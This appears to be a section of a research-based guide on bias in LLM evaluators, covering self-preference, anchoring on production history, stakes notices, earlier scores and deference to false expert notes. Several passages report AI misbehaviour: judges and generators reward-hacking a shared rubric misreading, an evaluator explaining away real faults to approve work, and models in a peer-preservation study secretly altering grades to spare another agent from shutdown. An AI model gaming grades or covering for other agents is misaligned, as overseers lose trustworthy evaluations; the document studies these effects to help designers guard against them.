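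Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its explanations. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, so a developer who checked only the explanations would have found nothing wrong. However, the prompt asked for only a brief reason. Each comparison also used only 100 pairs, so some of the smaller shifts could be chance, and both models are now old.

An artifact can contain text that indicates who made it. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), a study of LLM judges in five programming languages, gives an example in which a judge rejected faulty code and then accepted the same code once it included a cue of authority. In the study, superficial changes of this kind reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points. An orchestrator that renames files should also search inside them for author credits.

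### Recognising style

An evaluator may still recognise who wrote a text after the labels are removed. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with news summaries. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of two other models and of people 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could each identify their own summaries with more than 90% accuracy. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition caused the preference but acknowledged that a correlation could not prove it.

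Models have since become far better at recognising who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked current models who had written a set of stories, news articles and opinion pieces, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models cited clues such as spaces around dashes for Claude and a missing comma before "and" for GPT. They rarely identified the exact model version. Claude Fable 5.2, the best at this, did so for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

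Models can identify human authors too. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, even though the reviews had never been published.

These models were trying to identify the author. An evaluator asked to grade the work may not try to, and if the work is code, it may not be able to. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed five models solutions to short programming problems, one at a time, and asked each model whether it had written them. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on their own code and on other code, was between 49% and 58%, where guessing would score 50%. When asked to pick their own solution from a pair, most models chose the longer and better documented one.

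Barkhordar and Thapa found one clear case of self-preference. In comparisons with DeepSeek's code, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own code 75% of the time, while a neutral judge chose Haiku's code 63% of the time. Much of this came from a preference for documented code, which Haiku also showed when judging other models' work. Haiku's self-preference disappeared when the researchers removed comments and type annotations and gave local variables generic names. These edits did not change which tests the code passed.

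The same treatment would suit the order-download example, where the specification covers only the spreadsheet, but not a task whose specification asks for well-documented code, because the comments would then be part of the work. The treatment also leaves clues behind, and a classifier trained for the purpose could still attribute most of the stripped code well above chance. Four of the five judges were small, fast or older models, and their solutions averaged no more than 20 lines, so a frontier model reading a whole application might find clues that these judges missed.

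Prose is harder to disguise. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) found that light rewording made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers, but further neutralising the style brought the preference back. The judges could still recognise their own answers when the two answers expressed different opinions, and an orchestrator cannot remove that difference without changing the work.

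### How much self-preference is real

Self-preference is an LLM judge's tendency to score its own output above *equally good* output from others. Much of the dispute is over how to establish that two outputs are equally good. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. Judges also favoured some of their own wrong answers, particularly on questions they had handled badly.

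Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even a vote for one's own wrong answer proves little. A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, in which case it will often vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Their test has three steps:

1. Find questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
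2. Replace the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and record the probability again.
3. Subtract the second probability from the first. Any excess is self-preference.

Llama 3.1 70B was bad at spotting wrong answers to maths problems, but it didn't favour its own. Its 28% probability of voting for its own wrong answers looks like favouritism in isolation, but the probability was about 30% for other models' wrong answers.

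Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared, and roughly half of the individual findings lost statistical significance. When Roytburg and colleagues also reran the news-summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries.

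However, the 90% is an average over many judges and tasks. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points and Qwen2.5 72B by 19. One weakness of the method is that other language models decided which answers were inferior on open-ended tasks. Another is that if a replacement answer came from a model closely related to the judge, the judge might favour it too, and the subtraction would hide the bias.

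Later results are mixed. Chae and colleagues' blind scores fit the view that most self-preference is a measurement error, but their selections had no style to recognise. Popov's judges scored 90 AI-written texts, which did have recognisable styles. With plain filenames, and after adjustment for each judge's leniency and each writer's general quality, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points too high and Gemini 4 Argon 0.55 points too high, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 points too low. For GPT and Gemini, this bias was larger than the effect of putting the family's name in the filename, so removing the name would have left most of the bias in place.

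*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied judges that mark answers against a list of criteria. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, a small model from Google's Gemma family overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while Llama judges showed no strong self-preference. Criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify, produced comparatively little bias. This resembles BRANDO, where lack of blinding mattered most for subjective outcomes.

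### Evaluators that share training with the generator

Using a different model as the evaluator may not avoid self-preference, because developers often train one model on another's answers, and the student can pick up habits that its teacher rates highly. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses its title phrase for a judge's bias towards models that learned from the judge or a related model.

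They trained one copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on 30,000 responses from GPT-4o and another copy on responses from Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Gemini then each judged the two students against each other. The preference leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o awards its student 62% of the contests and Gemini awards the same student 38%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 24% above it. The actual score was 23.6%, and it fell as the relationship between the judge and the teacher became more distant:

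| Judge's relationship to the student's teacher | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company, same series of models | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The bias did not appear everywhere. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged each other's students, the score was close to zero.

Judges showed this bias even though they did no better than guessing when asked whether a response came from their own student. A trained classifier, by contrast, could tell three students apart 82% of the time. A judge that fails a recognition test may therefore still be biased.

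Rewriting the responses in a neutral style reduced the score from 17.5% to 9.0% for the GPT and Gemini pair, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for the Llama and Gemini pair. In a separate test against human verdicts, paraphrasing did not help. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples worked better, cutting the measured bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

Developers also can't easily tell which models are related. In the experiment by Desai and colleagues, the three best detectors attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts written by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. This is consistent with Anthropic's reports that both companies trained models on Claude's outputs. A developer who chose Claude to grade Kimi's work because different companies make them might get less independence than expected.

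### Hiding the names of the things under analysis

An evaluator can also be biased about the subject of the work. If it has to rank genes or companies by the figures in a table, it may recognize their names and draw on what it has read about them. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) proposes running the task once with the names and once with codes in their place, then comparing the results.

In the main test, Claude chose the 20 best drug targets from 100 candidate genes for each of four cancers, with instructions to use only the measurements supplied. Hiding the gene names changed 16% of the choices. With names, Claude ranked the well-known cancer gene KRAS first for colorectal cancer and cited its "proven therapeutic tractability", which was not in the data. When KRAS was labelled Gene_088, Claude ranked it fifth. With and without names, Claude chose the same 11 targets of approved drugs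 across the four cancers.

The KRAS explanation is good evidence that Claude used outside knowledge against its instructions. The 16% is harder to interpret, because Cuccarese ran each version only once per cancer, and two runs with the names visible might also have differed. In a similar test on about 500 large US companies, which used five runs, 35% of the top 20 changed. Some companies rose in four of the five runs when Claude could see their stock symbols, which is less likely to be chance.

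The equal recovery of approved targets also does not show that hiding names is harmless. Eleven targets is a small sample, and the program that picked the 100 candidates was optimised to rank approved targets highly. Only laboratory work could show whether the new candidates in the blinded lists are any better. Cuccarese claims only that the comparison makes the influence of names visible. Codes can also fail to hide a name, since a gene mutated in 42% of colorectal cancers is almost certainly KRAS.

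For some tasks, hiding the names removes information that the model needs. In *Identity or Evidence?* (2026), a model made 286 decisions about clinical outcomes from files of evidence. Its accuracy was 78% when it could see the names of genes and diseases and 53% when codes replaced them, barely better than always giving the more common answer. With the names but no evidence, its accuracy was 84%. The model evidently did not need the files to do well. But replacing the names with codes also made the figures in the files meaningless, so the drop from 78% to 53% does not show that the model had simply relied on names instead of evidence. An evaluator needs the names to check whether a ranking makes medical sense, but not to check whether it follows from a table.

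## Hiding from the evaluator how the work was made

Even if an artifact has no name on it, the evaluator may still receive its production history, which is like the clinical notes in a trial. An assessor who has read a doctor's note that a wound is "responding well" has an opinion before looking at the wound.

Suppose the specification in the order-download example requires refunds to be clearly marked. The coding agent decides that a minus sign in front of the amount is enough, and explains that anyone who uses spreadsheets will understand it. An evaluator that sees only the specification and the result has to decide for itself whether a minus sign is clear, while one that has also read the explanation starts from the generator's answer and may ask only whether the reason sounds sensible. This is *anchoring*, in which early information pulls a later judgement towards it. *Engineering Reliable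 Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about asking an agent to review its own work in the same conversation. The agent has already committed to a plan and justified it there, so another pass keeps the same selection of evidence and many of the same blind spots.

Fluent reasoning can also make a wrong answer look right, particularly to an evaluator that could not have solved the problem. And when the generator and evaluator are copies of one model, reading the same conversation over many rounds may lead both to the same misreading of the grading criteria. The generator then writes to suit the misreading, and the evaluator rewards it. (The history can also reveal misconduct that the finished work conceals, which is a reason not to hide it in every case.)

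### Essays edited with a shared history

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports what appears to be the first experiment on how much history the two agents should share. A model acting as author rewrote each of 23 college application essays, originally written by people, five times. After each version, the same model acting as judge gave advice and a score from 1 to 10. Both roles had a rubric covering grammar, depth of ideas, vividness of detail and style. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded.

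Twenty-three human raters with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same rubric. Three people rated each essay, and nobody rated two versions from the same sequence of edits.

Pan and colleagues varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. By the last round, the human ratings were falling while the judge's scores held steady. When the two roles saw different numbers of rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was not statistically significant.

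The researchers also had the same model score every essay without seeing any of the conversation, and these scores stayed close to the human ratings. This is equivalent to a within-trial comparison, and it is good evidence that the history inflated the scores of the judge that saw it. Shared training alone cannot explain the inflation, because both judges were the same model. However, the history included both the judge's own earlier scores and the author's drafts, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

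The finding about equal and unequal histories is weaker. Each combination had only 23 essays, so a real gap could easily fail to reach significance, and a gap that is significant in one condition but not in another does not show that the conditions differ. The pattern is also odd. When the judge saw three rounds and the author saw one, the judge's scores showed no clear inflation, even though it had more history to anchor on than when both saw one round.

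Pan and colleagues suggest that matching histories lead the two copies to exploit the same misreading of the rubric. Their results by criterion are consistent with this but do not prove it. For GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters both saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation, where the rubric leaves least room for interpretation. On the other criteria, the human ratings levelled off or fell. The gap between the judge's ratings and the humans' was smaller for GPT-4, and the human ratings of its later drafts rose. The researchers did not try different models in the two roles, so the experiment cannot show whether that would have helped.

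### Reviewing in a fresh session

The simplest way to remove the history is to open a new session and paste in only the finished work. Song (2026) tested this method, called Cross-Context Review, in a paper of the same name. Song cites a study by Tsui that gave some reason to expect it to work. In that study, 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors in text that seemed to come from somebody else.

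Song used 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and planted five errors in each, such as a business-day calculator that counted Saturdays. The same model reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions. A program compared the faults it reported with the 150 planted errors. *Precision* is the share of reported faults that matched a planted error, *recall* is the share of planted errors that the review found, and *F1* is a combined score that is high only if both are high.

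| Review | What the reviewer could read | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Single self-review | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with prompt | Original prompt and artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Repeated self-review | Whole conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

These are the corrected figures. The first version of the paper gave the single self-review an F1 of 24.6% and reported that the fresh session was significantly better than all three alternatives. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes the audit that changed these results. In one of the three self-review runs, 92% of the fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that a model had produced the descriptions, and therefore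 excluded the run. The change in the average implies that the excluded run had an F1 of about 20%, so it had made self-review look worse than it was. The other records for these four conditions also lack the model's raw output, and Song treats them as unverified.

In the revised paper, only the fresh session's advantage over repeated self-review still holds. The difference between the fresh session and a single self-review is now 1.5 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.26, before any correction for multiple comparisons). The advantage over the reviewer that saw the prompt came from the first run alone and is not significant across all three. The first version also said that the four conditions ranked in the same order in every run, but the fresh session came first only in the first run. The paper now recommends only that anyone who wants a second review get it in a fresh session.

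A difference in language confounds even this comparison. In the first run, two-thirds of the fresh-session reviews were in English, while most of the others were in Korean. Claude may reason better in English. However, the matching program looked for Korean keywords and may have missed correct findings in English, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

The reviewer that saw the original prompt scored low, but that is no reason to withhold the specification. The difference was not significant, and many of the planted errors were wrong facts or contradictions, which a reviewer can spot without knowing what the user asked for. Kumar and colleagues tested judges that had to check work against a source or a list of constraints, and the judges did much worse when they couldn't see it.

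In the later paper, Song also measured the overlap between pairs of reviews, which is the number of planted errors both reviews found divided by the number at least one found. The overlap was 52% for two fresh Claude sessions and 60% for a fresh session and a self-review, so removing the conversation did not noticeably change which errors Claude caught. A fresh Claude session overlapped less with other models, at 46% for GPT-5.4 and 37% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although differences in how many errors each model finds can also lower the overlap.

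In the first run, one fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two fresh reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference between them was not significant, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer.

### More rounds of review

A reviewer without the history might do better if it could ask the author questions. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested this on the same artifacts with new reviews, nearly all in Korean. A single fresh review had an F1 of 0.376. (This is higher than the 28.6% above because Song had improved the matching program.) Every version with a second round scored lower:

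- 0.303 when the reviewer asked questions, read the answers and reviewed again
- 0.293 when it saw its own questions but no answers
- 0.263 when Song pooled two independent fresh reviews

In the round with answers, reviewers found an average of 0.37 more planted errors per artifact but raised 3.24 more false alarms. Song suggests that asking a model to look again pressures it to report something new. Some reviewers also started to criticise the answers instead of the artifact.

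The scoring exaggerates the damage. It counts a second report of the same planted error as a wrong finding, which penalises any method that reviews the work twice. It also counts a genuine fault that nobody planted as a false alarm. Without the penalty for repeats, the published averages give an F1 of roughly 0.41 for one round and 0.35 to 0.37 for two, so a single round still scores higher, but by less.

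The experiment does not show what happens when a reviewer learns the real history, because the "author" answering the questions was a new session that had seen only the artifact and the questions. Song also builds on two results from the first version of *Cross-Context Review*. A correction has since replaced one, the 24.6% for self-review, and withdrawn the other, the conclusion that a fresh session beats a single self-review. The comparison between one round and two uses new data, so the correction does not affect it. However, Song's claim that separating contexts is "necessary and sufficient" relies on the earlier work, and the corrected results do not support it.

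### Showing a judge the generator's reasoning

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tests the effect of showing judges one part of the production history, the step-by-step reasoning that led to an answer. The judges saw a question and an answer, with or without that reasoning, and replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. The table shows results for 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. "Accepted" is the share of answers the judge called certain, and "accuracy" is how often its verdict was correct.

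| Generator (correct answers) | Judge | Accepted, without → with reasoning | Judge's accuracy, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B (23%) | Qwen3 8B | 58% → 88% | 58% → 33% |
| Qwen3 8B (23%) | GPT-4o | 44% → 41% | 74% → 74% |
| Qwen3 8B (23%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% → 19% | 76% → 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (46%) | Qwen3 8B | 47% → 94% | 76% → 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (46%) | GPT-4o | 53% → 92% | 88% → 52% |
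| DeepSeek-V3.1 (46%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% → 70% | 90% → 56% |

The small Qwen model accepted nearly every answer once it could read the reasoning. Claude used the weak generator's reasoning to find mistakes and became more accurate, although it also rejected more correct answers. But with DeepSeek's reasoning, Claude's accuracy fell by 34 points and GPT-4o's by 36. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning is well structured and plausible even when the answer is wrong. A developer who finds that reasoning helps a strong judge with one generator therefore cannot assume it will help with another.

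An easy test can hide this problem. On primary-school maths questions, reading the reasoning raised the small Qwen judge's accuracy from 75% to 95%. But 94% of the answers were correct and the judge accepted 99% of them, so it could score well with little ability to tell right from wrong. On harder maths questions, in a set where half the answers were wrong, reading the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 68% to 58%.

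Tu and colleagues then kept the answers the same but inserted four true, irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, about matters such as the Earth's orbit and the number of bones in the body. When these came at the start, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18% and the small Qwen judge's from 91% to 61%. When they came at the end, the rates fell only to 39% and 86%. The judges were reacting partly to how well the reasoning read. Training a generator against such a judge would reward it for polishing its explanations.

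These judges had to answer in one word without first working through the problem, and they could not look anything up. A judge that can test the work has less need to rely on the generator's account of it.

### Critics that can run the code

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, gave the evaluator that ability. (A harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools and determines when it has finished.) Seven recent coding models attempted tasks, and a separate model, Qwen3.7-Plus, reviewed each result in a fresh context. The reviewer could run the code but not change it, and it reported faults to the coding model, which then revised its work.

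The researchers always gave the critic the task and the coding model's changes. In half of the conditions they also gave it the full record of the model's reasoning, messages and actions. They told some critics to work only from the task's requirements, and others to also look for claims in the model's work and try to disprove them. The table shows the improvement over having no review. For the two coding benchmarks, this is the change in the percentage of tasks solved. For VisualBench, a set of tasks such as building a game or an interactive chart, it is how much more often, in percentage points, human raters preferred the reviewed version to the unreviewed one without knowing which was which.

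| Benchmark | Critic's instructions | Task and changes | With full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Requirements only | +6.9 | +9.5 |
| Terminal-Bench | Check claims | +5.9 | +8.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Requirements only | +6.6 | +3.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Check claims | +5.1 | +6.1 |
| VisualBench | Check claims | +21.2 | +13.2 |
| VisualBench | Check claims and view the result | +23.8 | +21.6 |

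Every kind of review helped on average, but showing the critic the full record had no consistent effect. It helped on Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, and hurt on VisualBench. On SWE-bench, which consists of faults in real software projects, whether it helped or hurt depended on the instructions. Most of these differences are small. Each coding benchmark had about 30 tasks, so a single task is worth around 3 percentage points. Because the full record also raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43% on the coding benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues recommend showing a critic only the task and the changes by default.

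The results do not contradict those of Tu and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues measured the quality of the work after revision, not the accuracy of the critic's verdict. A full record could help a critic explain how to repair a fault and still make the critic too ready to approve the work. Zhang and colleagues also warned critics in the prompts that the agent's claims might be false, and told them to judge only from what they observed when they ran the work. An evaluator that reads the same record without this warning, or that cannot run the work, may be easier to mislead.

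The experiment also had agents check their own work by running it again before finishing, which improved Terminal-Bench results by 4.1 points and slightly worsened those on SWE-bench. In one task, a model wrote a pattern to find dates in a log file, tested it and declared the job done. The critic then tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed the date. The model then fixed the fault. A fresh view of the task probably helped, but the critic was also a different model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the history.

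### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post shows how much two separate agents can still share. In the version for building applications, the planner kept the specification general, and the generator built one feature at a time. Before coding each feature, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify that it worked. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on what "done" meant. For the level editor of a video game maker, they agreed on 27 criteria. The evaluator then tested the result and failed it if any grade fell below a set threshold.

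This evaluator must at least have read the generator's plans and its proposals for testing them, which is much more than the reviewer in Song's fresh session saw. Some secondary accounts state that the evaluator never saw the generator's reasoning, but Anthropic's post contains no such statement.

Agreeing on the criteria before the work starts has a precedent in clinical trials, where researchers define the main outcome in the protocol before they collect any data. But a surgeon does not usually negotiate with the outcome assessor over what counts as healed. If the coding agent in the order-download example proposed to check only that refunds had a minus sign, and the evaluator agreed, the evaluator would grade the work using the coding agent's weak reading of "clearly marked". The evaluator in Anthropic's system was supposed to catch such proposals, and it could compare them with the planner's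 specification. The post reports no test of how often it caught them.

The evaluator was lenient even though it was separate from the generator. In early runs it found real faults, then reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tended to test superficially. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading seemed reasonable. Even then, the evaluator missed some faults in less obvious features. Hiding how the work was made could not have prevented the early approvals, because the excuses came from the evaluator's own reasoning.

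## Hiding stakes and earlier verdicts from the evaluator

An orchestrator can hide who made an artifact, and how, but still tell the evaluator what depends on the grade or what someone else thought of the work. In the order-download example, the system prompt might describe the evaluator as the last check before Friday's launch. The ticket for the feature might include a colleague's comment that refunds "still look wrong". After a failed round, the orchestrator might attach the previous score.

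Developers rarely mention stakes or earlier verdicts to influence the grade. They mention a launch to make the evaluator careful, and include a ticket because it contains requirements. Earlier scores often reach the evaluator by default. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes them persisting as a tag on a revision, a label from an earlier pipeline stage, or the result of a previous self-evaluation.

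An earlier verdict can anchor a new one, but it can also be evidence, since another reviewer may have noticed a real fault. The stakes are not evidence about the work being judged. A launch delay, for example, has no bearing on whether refunds are clearly marked. The stakes may still influence an LLM judge, because it learned from the writing and feedback of people, who often soften a verdict that will hurt somebody.

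### Telling the judge what its verdict will cause

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested how stakes affect judges' verdicts, using 1,520 fixed responses to prompts from three benchmarks. The responses included safe answers, refusals, overtly harmful answers and borderline cases, such as an accurate account of which household chemicals react dangerously that gave no safety advice. Three judges each labelled every response safe or unsafe under four system prompts, making 18,240 judgments. One prompt was neutral. Each of the other three added a different short notice: that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

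The largest shift on the two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, was in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The notice promising deployment cut the share of borderline responses it judged unsafe from 33.1% to 23.3%, although Gupta and colleagues had predicted that this promise would make judges stricter. In their discussion they attribute the drop to the threat of withdrawal, but their tables show that the threat lowered the figure only to 30.8%. Averaged across both benchmarks, each notice lowered each judge's rate of unsafe verdicts by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points.

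The main significance test is flawed because it counts ties as falls. Gupta and colleagues divided the results from these two benchmarks into 72 cells, one for each combination of judge, benchmark, type of response and notice. They report that the unsafe rate fell or stayed the same in 58 cells, and compare this with the 36 expected from coin tosses. But a judge that ignored every notice would score 72 out of 72. Their full tables also give a different total, with 46 falls and 10 ties, or 56 cells rather than 58, and 16 rises.

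If the cells were independent, 46 falls against 16 rises would still be very unlikely by chance, but the cells share baselines. For example, DeepSeek-V3 called one of 150 HarmBench refusals unsafe under the neutral prompt and none under the three notices, so one judgment produced three "lenient" cells. Half of the cells cover safe responses or refusals, where fewer unsafe verdicts mean better accuracy.

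The direction was much less consistent outside HarmBench. On WildGuard, 16 cells fell and 13 rose. On MT-Bench, a set of general questions not included in the count of 72, DeepSeek-V3's unsafe rate for flawed answers fell by as much as 12.5 points, but all three judges called refusals unsafe more often under every notice. The experiment also had no neutral notice of similar length and no repeat of the baseline. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of one judge's outcomes on individual prompts changed in an identical rerun, which is why a repeat matters. That study compared two closely matched models, so the rate may be lower elsewhere.

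The results are reasonable evidence that a notice about stakes can change borderline verdicts, but weak evidence that it generally makes judges lenient. All three judges are older open-weight models, so the size of the effect may be different in current models.

Gupta and colleagues searched the reasoning judge's explanations for terms that would suggest it had considered the stakes, such as "retrain", "decommission", "consequence" and "production", and reported no matches in 4,560 judgments. If the search worked, a developer scanning for those terms would have missed the bias. But the judge could have paraphrased the stakes or left them out of its written reasoning, so the search cannot show that the judge failed to consider them. It also does not support the paper's claim that the bias arises before the reasoning begins.

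Finding no matches at all is odd. Many of the responses concern dangerous chemicals or crimes, so words like "production" and "consequence" should occasionally appear for unrelated reasons. Running the search on text known to contain the terms would have shown whether it worked.

Newer models have also changed grades when the stakes were explicit. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) put eight models in situations where another agent faced shutdown, and all eight sometimes acted to protect it. In one task, a year of financial losses required the lowest grade, which would trigger the shutdown. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models altered the scores only when they thought nobody was watching. A developer who tests an evaluator under obvious supervision could therefore miss the problem.

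*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The models favoured the other agent more when records described it as a good collaborator, so an evaluator should not see that history either. A further test of four models replaced the agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The models protected the employee about as much, which suggests that they are not especially protective of other AI systems.

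### Scores and labels from an earlier round

Kapetanovic and colleagues measured the effect of a previous score by having eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, it was also told that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and a previous score. The researchers picked that score at random from below the pass mark, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

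Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they had this information, although for two of them the drop was under 0.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by an average of 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by an average of 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. In a real revision loop, a judge like this could reject work that the generator had already fixed. The effect was much smaller for code reviews (0.05 points) than for the other kinds of text (0.28 to 0.34), but each category contained only five texts.

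Removing just the old score may not be enough. In a closer look at one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 without any history, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it also saw an attempt number and an old score. Whether the old score was 1.0 or 3.9 made little difference. Because the attempt number and the old score always appeared together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

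Old labels caused similar errors when GPT-4.1 reviewed data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 cases that an earlier classifier had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. On 219 cases that the classifier had got right, attaching a false label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

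A warning to ignore the history eliminated the average loss of accuracy on those 219 cases. When GPT-4.1 scored a summary numerically, the same warning did not help, and asking the judge to reason step by step made the drop larger. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave the information out.

### A false note to a judge that can check

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether evaluators that can run code or query a database trust their own findings over somebody else's opinion. They used five sets of tasks, including file management, databases, web research and software repair. Four judges could read the full record of an agent's work and inspect the result with tools. Each judge assessed each piece of work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with a note in the system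 prompt saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

The table pools the results across all five sets. The last column shows each judge's accuracy if it received a note only when the note was wrong.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with misleading notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28% | 70.5% | 50.5% |
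| Qwen3 235B | 24% | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 74.7% | 66.8% |

The judge that was most accurate without notes was the least accurate with them. Sonnet's resistance may be partly favouritism, because it was judging its own work in two of the five sets. The rates also varied between tasks, from 3% for Sonnet on software repairs to 77% for Qwen on databases, though the latter is based on only 47 verdicts that were correct without notes.

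In one database task, an agent had to add 200 customer records. Without a note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were present and answered "yes", the task had succeeded, with 0.99 confidence. When given a note that an expert had verified the failure, the judge confirmed the same 200 records and acknowledged that the evidence strongly indicated success, but wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and answered "no", with 0.70 confidence in that verdict.

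Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models, including Opus 4.7, classify the reversals. The panel attributed 75% of Opus's reversals and 67% of Sonnet's to this kind of deference, in which the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. More investigation would therefore not have corrected most of the Claude models' errors. The smaller judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating early.

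Deferring to the note is not clearly a bias. The judges did not know the note was false, and if a real expert had verified the failure, a sensible judge might suspect that it had overlooked something itself. But a developer adds a second evaluator to get a second opinion, and an evaluator that defers does not provide one, even if deferring is reasonable.

The note's effect depended on its wording. In a separate test, Sonnet had to identify which kinds of fault a failed piece of work contained. After reading a note that said a domain expert had found the faults, Sonnet added 80% of those it had not already reported. It added 38% when the note cited an earlier LLM judge, and 22% to 24% when the note asked it to check for the faults instead of asserting them.

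Judges reversed an average of 11% of correct verdicts, across the judges and task sets, even when the note came from someone who had "only skimmed" the work. The researchers did not repeat the judgments without a note to measure ordinary variation, so some of those reversals might have happened anyway. Random variation is much less likely to explain the 31% average with the confident note.

### What to remove from the evaluator's input

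The orchestrator should hide the consequences of the *grade* from the evaluator but keep any consequences of *faulty work* that affect how serious a fault is. If an unmarked refund would cause errors in a customer's tax return, the specification should include that fact but omit the launch date.

| Field | In the order-download example | What the orchestrator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences of the grade | A fail will delay Friday's launch | Remove it |
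| Pass mark | The code needs seven out of ten | Apply it after grading |
| Revision history | This is the third attempt | Remove it |
| Earlier scores and labels | The last version scored five | Store them outside the evaluator's context |
| Reviewers' comments | "Still looks wrong. Finance needs refunds in their own column." | Move the requirement to the specification and withhold the opinion |
| Other evaluators' verdicts | Another judge passed the code | Withhold them until the evaluator has recorded its own |

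Comments need the most care because they often mix opinions with requirements. Deleting the whole comment in the table would leave the evaluator unaware that finance needs a separate column.

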